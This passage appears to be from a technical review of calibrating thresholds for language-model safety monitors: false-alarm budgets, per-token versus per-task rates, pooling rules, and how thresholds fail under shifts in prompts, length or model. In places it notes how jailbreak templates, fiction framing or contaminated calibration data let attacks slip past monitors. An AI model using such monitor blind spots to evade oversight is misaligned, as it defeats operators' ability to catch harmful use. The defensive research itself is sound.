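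The table compares two ways to allocate a total budget of about 5%. The PAD and DIJA attacks place text in the blank response beforehand, and anchoring changes the response partway through.

| Model and attack | One suitable signal at 5% | Three signals, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Dream-7B, direct harmful request | 84% | 78% |
| Dream-7B, PAD | 94% | 85% |
| Dream-7B, DIJA | 63% | 56% |
| Dream-7B, anchoring | 93% | 94% |
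| LLaDA-8B, PAD | 24% | 14% |

An operator who knew which attack was coming would usually do better with one signal. Since operators don't know this in advance, losing six to ten percentage points may be acceptable in order to cover all four attacks, at least on Dream-7B. On LLaDA-8B, the corrected monitor caught only 14% of PAD attacks and 8% of DIJA attacks. Its FPR was 5.1% on both models, slightly over the limit, probably because 1.67% of the 450 benign prompts is not a whole number.

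Bach and colleagues also tried a rule that needs no correction. It converts each signal to standard deviations from its benign average and sets one threshold on the largest. They recommend it as the default and blame the correction for most of the gap between good ranking and poor detection. Their results don't support that explanation well. In the four cases they report at a 10% budget, the new rule detected at least as many attacks as the corrected one, but gained at most 2.5 percentage points.

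A weighted combination fitted to labelled attacks changed the TPR much more. On LLaDA-8B, the TPR rose from 29% to 57% for PAD and from 21% to 54% for DIJA, but on Dream-7B it fell from 91% to 78% for PAD. The combination is in effect a small probe, so it loses the advantage of not needing harmful examples.

### Unusual is not the same as harmful

The main objection to divergence scores is that they measure distance from a reference set rather than harm. A harmless poem in a rare dialect may score high, while a plainly worded request for help with a crime may score low. Min and colleagues' monitor caught 92% to 100% of one family of role-play jailbreaks. On Qwen2.5-14B, it also flagged 92% of harmful requests that had no jailbreak wording, but on Llama-3-8B it flagged only 27%, not far above its false-alarm rate.

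Harmless requests can also resemble harmful ones. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) describes a detector that tracks how uncertainty changes inside the model. It separated harmful prompts well from routine requests, but much less well from benign prompts on sensitive subjects. One of the prompts labelled benign asked for an email that gets a user to enter login details, so some of the overlap may come from doubtful labels.

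Defenders of anomaly scores answer that attacks tend to be unusual. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) argues that jailbreak prompts are essentially unlike models' training data because they rely on odd characters and disguised meanings. This is plausible for jailbreaks of that kind but doesn't help with plainly worded requests.

Chen and colleagues group benign cases by their sparse-autoencoder features and measure how far a new case lies from the nearest group. On five models with at least 8 billion parameters, the better of their two methods had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.94 without using any harmful examples, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 for a supervised probe. The distance scores therefore contain a good deal of information about harm, but the probe is clearly better for known kinds of harm.

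Another option is to add some information about harm. When Chen and colleagues calibrated with 1% of harmful or otherwise unfamiliar data, their methods came close to the best achievable performance. *TrajGuard* (2026) measures the distance to both a malicious and a benign reference region, so an unusual but harmless case need not count as an attack. Both approaches again depend partly on known attacks.

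Developers can also measure distance along a direction related to harm. Bach and colleagues set each signal's threshold to flag 5% of ordinary prompts, then tested it on XSTest, a set of safe prompts that sound dangerous. The signals flagged between 0% and 4% of these. Such a score can still fail in another language, however. On Chinese prompts, the TPR for direct harmful requests fell from 78% to 6%, even with new thresholds, because LLaDA refused in Chinese and the score counted only English refusal words. After the researchers derived a Chinese word list, that signal's AUROC rose from 0.80 to 0.96.

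The objection matters most when an alarm keeps the user from getting an answer. Min and colleagues' monitor replaces the answer with a standard safe message, so at the false positive rates in their backdoor tests it would refuse roughly one in seven ordinary requests. A second model could check whether each flagged request was harmful as well as unusual.

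## Whether to count false alarms per token, per response or per task

If a monitor refuses one in seven ordinary requests and its refusals are independent, a user who makes ten requests has a 79% chance of at least one refusal. The false-positive rate is 14% or 79% depending on the alarm unit, which is whether an alarm is counted once per token, response, conversation or whole task.

Researchers usually report the FPR per row of a dataset, and a row may be one response or one step in an agent's task. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' comparison, for example, the 1% budget allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless steps. Gao objects that the burden on operators depends on how many tasks have false alarms. If an alarm halts an agent until a reviewer arrives, the customer has to wait whether one step was flagged or five were.

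The row rate doesn't depend on the length of tasks, so it is easier to compare across studies. It is also the right measure when every alarm has the same minor consequence, such as one call to a second model. The task rate matters more when the first alarm stops the work. For some purposes, even a task may be too narrow a unit. With a 1% FPR per conversation, a user who has 50 independent conversations in a month has about a 39% chance of being interrupted at least once.

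### How small rates compound

Suppose a benign task gives the monitor n chances to raise an alarm, each with probability p. If the chances are independent, the monitor stays silent throughout with probability (1 − p)^n, so

Pr(at least one alarm) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Rate per chance, p | n = 1 | n = 5 | n = 10 | n = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.0% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 18.2% |
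| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% |

The chances are rarely independent. An odd document in an agent's context may raise the score at every step, so that false alarms cluster in a few tasks. As with several signals joined by "or", the rate is lowest when all the alarms fall on the same tasks and highest when no task has more than one:

p ≤ task rate ≤ min(1, n · p)

Two monitors can therefore have the same FPR per row and very different FPRs per task.

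In practice, two monitors' false alarms can overlap only partly. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) ran two monitors on the same robot. Of 75 successful runs in one test, one monitor raised a false alarm on 14, the other on 13, and at least one of them on 21.

To find the rate per chance that meets a task budget alpha, solve the formula for p:

p = 1 − (1 − alpha)^(1/n)

A 1% false-alarm budget over ten independent chances allows 0.1005% per chance, almost the same as the 0.1% from the Bonferroni correction. For a 500-token response, the correction allows 0.002% per token. That limit is probably much stricter than necessary, because the scores of neighbouring tokens tend to rise and fall together.

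### Calibrating on the highest score

The operator can avoid guessing about dependence by taking the highest score in each benign task and applying the percentile rule to those maxima. The table shows five invented benign conversations with four responses each.

| Conversation | Response scores | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.5 |
| B | 1.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.2 | 1.1 |
| C | 0.4, 0.7, 1.8, 0.3 | 1.8 |
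| D | 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.9 |
| E | 0.6, 0.0, 1.4, 0.5 | 1.4 |

With a 20% budget per response, four of the 20 responses may raise an alarm, so T is the fifth-highest score, 0.8. The four alarms fall in B, C, D and E, so the monitor interrupts 80% of the conversations. With a 20% budget per conversation, only one of the five maxima may exceed T, so T is 1.4 and only C raises an alarm.

The guarantee rule can also use the maxima instead of single scores. Schirmer and colleagues' guarantee already covers any alarm within one output, but an agent may produce many outputs during one task, so Gao takes the maximum over the whole task. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, a 2026 paper on robot monitors, likewise takes the highest score from each calibration run and sets T at the 90th percentile of those scores.

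The higher threshold misses a harmful conversation whose highest score is 1.2. But a harmful task also gives the monitor several chances to catch it. If an agent takes ten harmful steps and the monitor has an independent 20% chance of catching each one, it catches the task 89% of the time, though an alarm on the tenth step may come too late to help. Combining a TPR per step with an FPR per task therefore makes the monitor look worse than it is.

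### Why ten rows are not ten cases

The 20 responses above provide only five calibration cases. Responses in one conversation share a user, a subject and often the same documents, so if one scores high, the others probably will too.

Suppose 5% of benign tasks are unusual and score high. A calibration set of 300 rows from 300 different tasks will almost certainly include some of them. If the 300 rows come from 30 tasks, with ten rows each, there is a 21% chance that the set includes none. The threshold T will then be too low for these tasks, even though the set has 300 rows.

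In Gao's test on web agents, 173 completed runs contained 2,237 scored actions, or about 13 per run. The calibration set had only 23 distinct kinds of benign task, and a 10% false-alarm budget at 95% confidence needs 29, so the monitor abstained. One run of each kind would have produced about 300 scored actions, so an analyst who counted actions would have thought the set was large enough.

Taking one maximum per task accounts for dependence within a task but not between tasks. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) calibrates on the maximum from each robot run and warns that hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in operator behaviour can make later runs differ from the calibration runs.

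### Pooling rules at the same task budget

Instead of taking the maximum, an operator can combine each benign task's scores into a single score with a mean or a rolling average, then set T at a percentile of those combined scores. Using the same percentile for each method gives them all the same task-level FPR, so we can compare them by TPR.

In the next table, benign token scores are independent and follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Harmful conversations contain a ten-token passage whose scores average 3, with the same spread. Each rule has a separate threshold for each length, chosen to give a 1% FPR per conversation.

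| Tokens per conversation | T for the maximum | TPR, maximum | TPR, mean | TPR, highest ten-token average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.09 | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 100 | 3.72 | 93% | 75% | over 99% |
| 1,000 | 4.26 | 67% | 8% | over 99% |

A longer conversation has more chances of one very high benign score, so the threshold on the maximum score has to rise. With the mean, 990 ordinary tokens dilute the ten harmful ones. The rolling average does best here, but its window happens to match the length of the harmful passage. A much longer window would dilute the passage too.

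Most services apply a single threshold, T, to conversations of many lengths. In this example, a maximum-score threshold of 3.72 flags 1% of benign conversations with 100 tokens but 9.6% of those with 1,000. Calibrating on the real mixture of lengths keeps the overall false-alarm rate within the limit, but most false alarms still occur in long conversations. The operator could set a separate threshold for each range of lengths, but this requires more calibration data and makes the monitor less sensitive to each step of a long task. An operator might also prefer to allow more false alarms on a day of agent work than on a one-line reply.

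McKenzie and colleagues also tried two compromises between the mean and the maximum. One weights each token by its probe score, and the other learns the weights from the training data.

Published comparisons of pooling rules often use AUROC instead of detection at a fixed false-positive rate. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.952 for the last token, 0.932 for the mean over the response, 0.885 for the maximum and 0.853 for the mean over all tokens. The order could be different at a 1% false-positive rate, or for long agent transcripts, since none of the texts was longer than 512 tokens.

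Gao's results suggest that AUROC is a poor guide to this choice. In his test of hidden instructions, a monitor that averaged activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.922, while one that used only the final token had an AUROC of 0.803. At a 10% false-positive budget, the averaging monitor detected 10.5% of harmful cases and the final-token monitor detected 52.6%. The comparison is uneven because the averaging monitor's actual FPR was 0% and the final-token monitor's was 18.7%, and because one AUROC was calculated over single attempts and the other over whole cases.

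### One attempt or ten

The same test shows how the number of attempts per task affects an operating point. It uses AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker hides instructions in the material an agent reads. The agent tried each case up to ten times. Gao counted a false alarm if any safe attempt scored above T, and a detection if any unsafe attempt did. A case with both safe and unsafe attempts can therefore count as both a false alarm and a detection.

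He then recalculated the results using only the first one, three or five attempts, setting new thresholds each time. The table compares his text-based monitor with a joint monitor that also uses activations.

| Attempts | Cases with a safe attempt / an unsafe attempt | Text, 5% budget: FPR, TPR | Joint, 5% budget: FPR, TPR | Text, 10% budget: FPR, TPR | Joint, 10% budget: FPR, TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
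| 1 | 34 / 14 | 0%, 35.7% | 0%, 14.3% | 8.8%, 64.3% | 11.8%, 64.3% |
| 3 | 55 / 31 | 3.6%, 19.4% | 0%, 0% | 12.7%, 74.2% | 10.9%, 71.0% |
| 5 | 66 / 33 | 1.5%, 9.1% | 0%, 3.0% | 12.1%, 66.7% | 10.6%, 66.7% |
| 10 | 75 / 38 | 2.7%, 5.3% | 0%, 2.6% | 20.0%, 57.9% | 20.0%, 57.9% |

At a 5% budget, the text monitor's TPR falls from 35.7% (5 of 14 cases) with one attempt to 5.3% (2 of 38) with ten. These counts are small, and at a 10% budget the TPR does not decline steadily. When Gao evaluated each of the ten attempts separately, the text monitor's TPR at a 10% budget varied widely by attempt, from 4.8% to 94.4%. At a 5% budget, only four of the ten attempts had enough benign calibration cases to set a threshold.

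The data are too sparse to establish how detection changes with the number of attempts, but they support Gao's warning against taking a threshold from a ten-attempt benchmark and using it in a service where the agent tries once. A threshold set to allow for the highest of ten benign scores is usually too high for a single attempt. Conversely, a threshold with a 5% FPR on single attempts could flag about 40% of benign tasks if the agent tries ten times and the alarms are independent, or up to 50% if they are not. If the agent stops at its first alarm, the threshold needs a separate calibration, because Gao's calculation includes later attempts that the agent never makes.

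*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports a more extreme failure, in which a threshold from CoSafe, a benchmark whose data include many single-message attacks, flagged all 120 benign conversations in a sample of multi-turn chats. The change of unit may be only part of the reason, since the content also differed.

### Thresholds that change during a task

A constant T on task maxima has to allow for the moment when benign scores are highest. For a robot, that may be when it grasps an object, and the same score while its arm moves through empty space could be a sign of trouble. Several robot monitors from 2026 therefore use a threshold that varies with time. *Foresight* (2026) gives the usual form, a functional conformal band:

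T(t) = μ(t) + q · σ(t)

Here μ(t) and σ(t) are the mean and spread of successful runs' scores at time t. To choose q, the analyst finds the largest value of (s(t) − μ(t))/σ(t) in each calibration run and takes the (1 − alpha) quantile of these maxima. As before, calibrating on maxima makes the false-alarm budget apply to the whole run. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) notes that the guarantee requires calibration and test runs to be exchangeable.

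Suppose benign scores average 0.2 with a spread of 0.1 during movement, and 0.6 with a spread of 0.2 during a grasp. If the threshold is the average plus q times the spread, with q = 2, it is 0.4 during movement and 1.0 during a grasp. A score of 0.7 then raises an alarm during movement but not during a grasp, while a constant threshold of 1.0 would raise no alarm in either case.

Setting a separate percentile at each moment brings back the compounding problem, because a run has a new chance of a false alarm at every moment. Liu and colleagues compared this method with the band, measuring time as a share of a typical run and averaging over budgets from 5% to 25%. The band had a balanced accuracy of 74.4% on one robot model and 83.8% on another, compared with 61.8% and 79.0% for separate percentiles, though separate percentiles raised alarms earlier. Dividing each run into ten stages with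 one percentile threshold per stage gave 63.8% and 78.2%.

That comparison had no constant threshold. Podolinsky and colleagues include one, which they set using run maxima. Their early true positive rate (TPR) is the share of failures for which the alarm came at or before the failure.

| FPR target | Tasks | Constant T: FPR, early TPR | Band: FPR, early TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Familiar | 9.3%, 53.4% | 9.8%, 33.9% |
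| 20% | Familiar | 19.2%, 72.9% | 18.0%, 54.4% |
| 50% | Familiar | 46.1%, 92.1% | 49.0%, 90.6% |
| 20% | New | 37.2%, 61.8% | 30.7%, 47.0% |

On familiar tasks, the constant threshold caught many more failures early at the stricter targets, with about the same FPR. This may be because the probe's scores already account for the phase, since it reads the whole history of a run. Liu and colleagues found that the best calibration method can differ between monitors, and used validation data to choose one for each. On new tasks, neither threshold met its target.

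A band also needs a timeline shared by all runs. A run's length isn't known until it ends, so Liu and colleagues used the average length of successful runs and kept the last threshold for any run that went on longer. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) uses a constant threshold, T, because its episodes vary in length. It had only 20 calibration runs and a 5% budget, so T was in effect the highest of the 20 runs' maximum scores, and one odd run could raise it sharply.

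Conversations with language models vary even more in length and seldom have fixed phases, so a constant threshold on each task's maximum score seems the better default. A band is more promising for an agent that repeats the same procedure, if its benign scores change predictably from stage to stage and the operator has enough runs to estimate the band.

Neither threshold works well when harm shows up only as many slightly raised scores. A sequential test can add up such evidence. *E-valuator* (2025) tracks the ratio

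M(t) = Pr(scores so far, given a failed run)/Pr(scores so far, given a successful run)

and raises an alarm when M(t) exceeds a threshold. If the probabilities are exact, M(t) averages 1 on successful runs, and a result called Ville's inequality limits the chance that it ever exceeds 1/alpha to at most alpha, however long the run. For a 5% budget, the threshold is 20. If every score is twice as common in failed runs as in successful ones, M(t) reaches 16 after four steps and 32 after five, so the fifth step raises an alarm even though no single score was unusual.

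In practice, the operator has to estimate the ratio from labelled runs of both kinds, which weakens the guarantee. Schirmer and colleagues describe a variant that accepts a small risk of an unlucky calibration sample in return for a less cautious threshold. In their experiments, the sequential tests raised alarms later than a constant threshold did, so they suit harm that builds up slowly better than harm that a single step can cause.

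## Whether a threshold holds on different prompts

Changing the prompts can multiply the false-positive rate, as can changing the alarm unit. In a test by Tehabsim and colleagues, thresholds meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts usually flagged 10% to 30% of harmless prompts from real users.

### From curated prompts to real users

The test covered five detectors, four of which use a model's internal signals. One of these four is the linear probe described earlier. MTK ranks a prompt's nearest benign and harmful reference examples at each layer, GradSafe compares gradients (the directions in which training would adjust the model), and HiddenDetect checks the activations for signs of refusal. The fifth detector, included for comparison, measures only how improbable the text is. The researchers ran all five on 7- or 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna.

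For each of the 20 pairs of detector and model, T was set for a 5% false positive rate (FPR) on 200 Dolly prompts, then tested on 500 benign prompts from WildChat and 500 from ToxicChat, both collections of real users' messages. On each collection, 19 of the 20 pairs exceeded 5%. The exception on both was HiddenDetect on Mistral, whose FPR fell below 5%. MTK's FPR on ToxicChat ranged from 11.6% to 27.2%.

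The table shows the linear probe's results. The TPR is an average over twelve kinds of jailbreak.

| Model | FPR on ToxicChat, T from Dolly | FPR on WildChat, T from Dolly | TPR, T from Dolly | TPR, T from ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 23.2% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 17.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 25.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 15.2% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

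Sampling error from the small calibration set of 200 prompts doesn't explain these rates. Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that chance alone would rarely push the FPR above about 9%, and 16 of the 20 ToxicChat results are higher than that. They also calibrated MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat, which gave a lower FPR than the Dolly threshold did. They describe this control only for MTK, but it supports the view that the source of the prompts matters more than their number.

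Part of the gap may come from training, since Dolly supplied 300 of the 800 benign examples used to build the MTK and probe scores. Both detectors had learned to treat prompts of this kind as benign, and removing exact duplicates from the calibration set doesn't undo that. Training can't explain the whole gap, because the improbability score uses no such examples and its FPR on ToxicChat was still 12% to 17%.

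Some of the alarms might also be correct, since WildChat's benign labels were assigned automatically, but removing prompts with explicit signs of a jailbreak made little difference. Thresholds set on ToxicChat worked better on WildChat than thresholds set on Dolly did, and the same was true of WildChat thresholds on ToxicChat, although neither transferred exactly.

Setting T on ToxicChat lowered the probe's FPR on new ToxicChat prompts to about 3–5%, but its TPR fell by 20 to 36 percentage points. Recalibration does not explain all of this drop, because on Llama-2 the probe never detected 95% of attacks at a 5% FPR on real users' prompts. Depending on T, it could detect 95% with an FPR of about 20%, or 70% with an FPR of 4%. With the FPR limited to 1%, no internal detector had an average TPR above 41.6% on any model.

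The lost detections were concentrated in certain attacks. With MTK on Llama-2, the TPR for one family of attacks that adds a string of characters to a harmful request was 11.4% at an FPR of 5.4% and 100% at an FPR of 7.6%. Among 500 benign test prompts, that difference in FPR is 11 prompts.

### Why the upper tail moves

Tehabsim and colleagues found that Dolly prompts scored lower than real users' prompts, which made T too low. If curated prompts like these also resemble one another more than users' prompts do, their scores will vary less, which will lower T further.

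Suppose scores on curated prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The threshold is then 1.64 for a 5% FPR budget and 2.33 for a 1% budget. The next table shows the FPR on real traffic if its scores have a mean of 0.5, a standard deviation of 1.2, or both.

| Real traffic | FPR with the 5% threshold | FPR with the 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Same as curated prompts | 5.0% | 1.0% |
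| Higher mean | 12.6% | 3.4% |
| Wider spread | 8.5% | 2.6% |
| Both | 17.0% | 6.4% |

With both changes, the FPR is 3.4 times the 5% budget but 6.4 times the 1% budget. Strict budgets are more fragile because their thresholds sit further out in the tail of the scores, where a small shift changes the FPR by a larger proportion.

Bringing the false positive rate back to 5% requires raising the threshold T from 1.64 to 2.47. If harmful scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, this lowers the true positive rate from 91% to 70%. If the target false positive rate is 1%, the true positive rate falls from 75% to 39%.

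Tehabsim and colleagues don't report whether Dolly scores vary less, but te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026), in *WoE Wrote It?*, found this with another kind of detector, which looks for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text from a particular model. Innocent text from every source had an average score near zero, but the standard deviation was about 0.9 for unwatermarked text from the same model and 1.0 to 1.3 for human text, text from another model family and text from a fine-tuned version of the model.

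A threshold T set to flag 1% of the unwatermarked model's own text flagged 1.8% to 4.7% of the text from the other sources. Normal distributions with those standard deviations would give 1.8% to 5.4%, so the difference in spread seems enough to explain the higher rates.

A statistical guarantee doesn't prevent any of this, since it assumes, as Gao notes, that calibration cases and future cases come from one distribution.

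### From short prompts to very long ones

Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds for their Gemini probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They made the long harmless prompts by adding whole code repositories to ordinary coding questions from the short test set. The long attacks were harmful requests placed before, after or inside similar code.

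| Probe | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Linear, highest running average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% |

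The attention probe takes a weighted average of the token scores, so long prompts diluted its signal much as they did for the mean-pooled probe. MultiMax adds up the highest token score for each of 20 learned patterns, and it flagged four in five of the long harmless prompts. An operator could not have predicted from the two probes' false-positive rates on short prompts (0.3% and 1.1%) that they would fail in opposite ways on long ones.

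The selected probe takes the highest weighted average over any ten tokens, a compromise between the two. Training the attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

We can't tell from these error rates whether a separate threshold for long prompts would have been enough. MultiMax missed none of the long attacks, so a higher T might have removed many false alarms while missing few attacks, or the scores of long attacks and long harmless prompts might have overlapped completely. An AUROC for long prompts alone would help to distinguish the two cases.

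### Other thresholds that researchers froze

A change of subject can have a similar effect. The backdoor monitor in *SpecGuard* raises an alarm when a large model accepts too few of a small model's drafted tokens. Without any trigger, the average acceptance rate was about 0.83 on school mathematics problems but 0.68 on summaries. An operator who calibrated only on mathematics might set the alarm at 0.70, and the monitor would then flag a typical clean summary. The acceptance rate was still a useful signal. Triggered responses had much lower rates on average than clean ones in every subject, and the AUROC was 0.874 even on summaries, the hardest case.

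Other studies varied the attacks instead of the benign prompts. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three detectors that read text rather than activations. It set each detector's threshold at the 99th percentile of scores on ordinary prompts, then kept that threshold for other kinds of attacks, such as instructions hidden in emails and tables. The miss rate ranged from 1% to 97%, depending on the detector and the attack.

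A threshold can also keep its FPR and still miss most of the attacks that succeed. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied a harmfulness score based on a model's attention, which determines how strongly each token draws on the others. With T set for a 5% FPR, the actual rate was 5.7%. The researchers then wrapped 100 harmful requests in jailbreak templates, which lowered their scores. The filter blocked 31 of the 73 attacks that would have failed anyway, but only 4 of the 27 that would have succeeded. Twenty-seven is a small sample, but the researchers found the same pattern with several target models and attack families. Recalibrating on benign prompts could not have fixed this, because the FPR was already close to its target.

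Which detector works best can also depend on the test prompts. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) tested text detectors on three shifted test sets that they had kept out of training and threshold selection. No single type of detector was best on all three.

### Calibrating on the service's own traffic

When the benign distribution changes, the most direct remedy is to calibrate on recent traffic from the service itself. This also restores the conditions for a statistical guarantee, at least until the traffic changes again. A new service can't do this because it has no traffic yet, and an established service's traffic may contain unlabelled attacks.

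How much those attacks matter depends mainly on how common they are relative to the budget. In the bell-curve example, a 1% threshold set on purely benign real traffic detects 39% of harmful cases. That falls only to about 38% if 0.1% of the calibration cases are unnoticed attacks. If 1% are, it falls to 32%, because attacks then make up about a third of the calibration cases above T.

The result can be much worse if the unnoticed attacks are the ones with the highest scores. Shire and Kim (2026) tested this case in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, resetting thresholds after a model update. When such attacks made up 1% of 1,000 supposedly benign prompts, a threshold set for a 1% budget detected at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

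Operators can reduce this risk by labeling only the highest-scoring conversations, since only those affect T. With a 1% budget and 10,000 conversations, reviewers would start at the top and read about 100, plus one more for each attack they remove. But reviewers may disagree about borderline requests, and removing every suspicious one would make the calibration set easier than real traffic, so T would again be too low.

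### Separate thresholds for separate groups

If long prompts or fiction score higher than other traffic, an operator can set a separate threshold for them. The best threshold can differ widely between sources. *When Benchmarks Lie*, a 2026 study of malicious-prompt classifiers, reports values from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. Some of that range may come from differences in the proportion of harmful prompts, because the thresholds were chosen by F1, which depends on that proportion.

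In the earlier example of uneven false alarms, a tenth of the traffic was fiction with an FPR of 8%, and the rest had an FPR of 0.2%. Normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1 give about the same rates if the mean is 1.5 for fiction and 0 for other prompts, and T is 2.89. If harmful requests have a mean score of 3 and the same spread, whether or not they are written as fiction, the shared threshold catches 54% of them.

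Setting a separate threshold for each group, with a 1% false-alarm rate in each, gives T = 3.83 for fiction and 2.33 for other prompts. This is fairer to novelists, who now get false alarms at the same rate as everyone else. But the monitor catches only 20% of harmful requests written as fiction, compared with 75% of plainly worded ones, so users can make detection less likely by wording a request as fiction. Separate thresholds also require more calibration data.

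*Improving the Reliability of Anomaly Detection for Encrypted OPC UA Traffic* (2026) describes a more cautious version for industrial networks. The operator keeps the original threshold everywhere except in one context, where normal activity has caused false alarms. The procedure tests only thresholds just above the scores of existing alarms, so in that context it can remove alarms, possibly including correct ones, but cannot add any.

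### The strictest of several thresholds

An operator who can't reliably sort prompts into groups can calculate a threshold for each benign source and use the highest:

T = max over sources of the (1 − alpha) quantile

Te Lintelo and colleagues set a threshold for each of their four sources of innocent text, using about 1,000 texts from each, and kept the highest. This keeps every source within the FPR budget, apart from sampling error. Pooling the texts and taking one percentile would have limited only the average FPR, which depends on how many texts each source contributes. On new texts, the average FPR was between 0.4% and 1.3% for human text, text from another model family and text from a fine-tuned model.

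In six versions of the watermark on two models, the highest threshold came from the fine-tuned model three times, from human text twice and from the other model family once. It would have been hard to guess in advance which source would give the highest threshold.

The loss of detection was modest for the watermark detector, which still found 92.5% of watermarked texts on average. The loss could be larger for an activation monitor whose sources differ more. In the bell-curve example, the stricter of the two 5% thresholds, 2.47, flags 5% of real traffic but only 0.7% of curated prompts, and the TPR is 70% for attacks on either. One unusual or contaminated source can also raise T for all sources.

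The method protects only against differences that the sources include. None of the four sources contained text generated by greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. When te Lintelo and colleagues switched a model to greedy decoding, the FPR on innocent text rose to as much as 5.5%.

### Reweighting old calibration cases

If the mix of prompts has changed but the kinds of prompt have not, the operator can keep the old calibration cases and give more weight to those that have become more common. Tibshirani and others proposed this method, weighted conformal prediction, in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019). The weight of a case x is

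w(x) = (frequency of x in new traffic)/(frequency of x in the calibration set)

For a new conversation with score s and weight w, the earlier conformal formula becomes

p = (w + Σ wᵢ · 1[sᵢ ≥ s])/(w + Σ wᵢ)

where the sums run over the calibration cases. The monitor still raises an alarm if p is at most alpha. As *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains, equal weights give back the ordinary rule, while extra weight on difficult cases raises the threshold.

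Suppose 20 of the 200 calibration conversations in the earlier example are long, but half of new traffic is long. Each long conversation then has a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each short one 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. Suppose also that the three highest scores are 3.9 (long), 3.1 (short) and 2.2 (long). The unweighted rule gave T = 1.5 for a 5% budget. With the weights, a new short conversation raises an alarm if it scores above 2.2, and a new long one if it scores above 3.1. The two thresholds differ because the formula includes the new conversation's own weight.

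Weighting makes the calibration set less informative because a few cases carry much of the weight. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that this makes the realised rate more variable. The effective sample size, commonly estimated as (Σ wᵢ)²/Σ wᵢ², is 72 here instead of 200.

Guarantees for a single calibration set can weaken even more. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which one rare kind of case becomes 21 times as common, while everything else stays almost the same. Any bound that scales with the largest weight is then as loose as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller. A 1% budget at 95% confidence would then require about 6,300 benign cases instead of 299.

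The method also can't account for kinds of prompts missing from the calibration set, as *KMM-CP* (2026) states explicitly. If a service opens in China and its old calibration set has no Chinese prompts, the method has none to give more weight to. And the weights correct only for differences in the features used to compute them, so weights based on length alone won't correct for a change from long novels to long programs.

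Operators rarely know the weights, so they have to estimate them from a sample of new prompts. It then seems simpler to score that sample and calibrate on it directly. Weighting the old cases is more attractive when reviewers have carefully checked them for attacks and no one has checked the new ones.

### Measuring the rate on a particular service

Even with these remedies, the operator still needs to measure the realised FPR on the service that will use the monitor. The operator can run the monitor on recent traffic without acting on its alarms, as Anthropic did for a month with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This doesn't require many labels, because when attacks are rare, the share of all conversations that raise an alarm is practically an upper limit on the FPR. If that share is within budget, so is the FPR. If it is too high, reviewers can read a sample of the flagged conversations to find out whether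 the alarms are false.

This check must use a large enough sample of traffic that is separate from the calibration set. If the true FPR is 1%, 1,000 independent benign conversations have less than a 5% chance of producing 16 or more false alarms, so a count that high is good evidence that T is too low. The operator should also count alarms separately for long prompts, prompts in other languages and any other group that might score differently.

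Measuring a monitor's detection rate requires known attacks in the forms found in real traffic, such as a harmful request buried in a large code repository. A low alarm rate alone doesn't show that a threshold works, because the monitor may also be missing attacks. In the Gemini tests, the attention probe flagged none of the long harmless prompts but missed 88% of the long attacks.

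## Whether a threshold survives a change of model

Updating a model changes its activations, so the monitor's scores on benign prompts can shift even if users keep sending the same ones.

### Moving a monitor to a different model

An operator who replaces Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen2.5-3B can't reuse the old probe. The probe has 4,096 weights, one for each activation that Llama-3.1-8B produces per token at a layer, and Qwen2.5-3B produces only 2,048. Equal width wouldn't be enough either, because two models can store their information in different directions, as *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) points out. For example, the 17th activation might track politeness in one model and punctuation in another.

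The scale of the scores also differs. A new probe might give benign prompts scores from −40 to 60 where the old one gave −3 to 4. A threshold of 2.2 would then be far too low, but the 99th percentile of benign scores would still correspond to a 1% budget. The operator can keep the prompts, the budget and the percentile rule, but has to train new weights and recompute T. The same is true of a divergence score, which also needs a new benign reference.

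Bakker and Louizos avoid training new weights by describing each prompt in terms that all models share. They choose a few hundred example prompts, called anchors, and run them through every model. For a new prompt, they join the activations from all layers into one long list u and measure its angle to the corresponding list aᵢ for each anchor:

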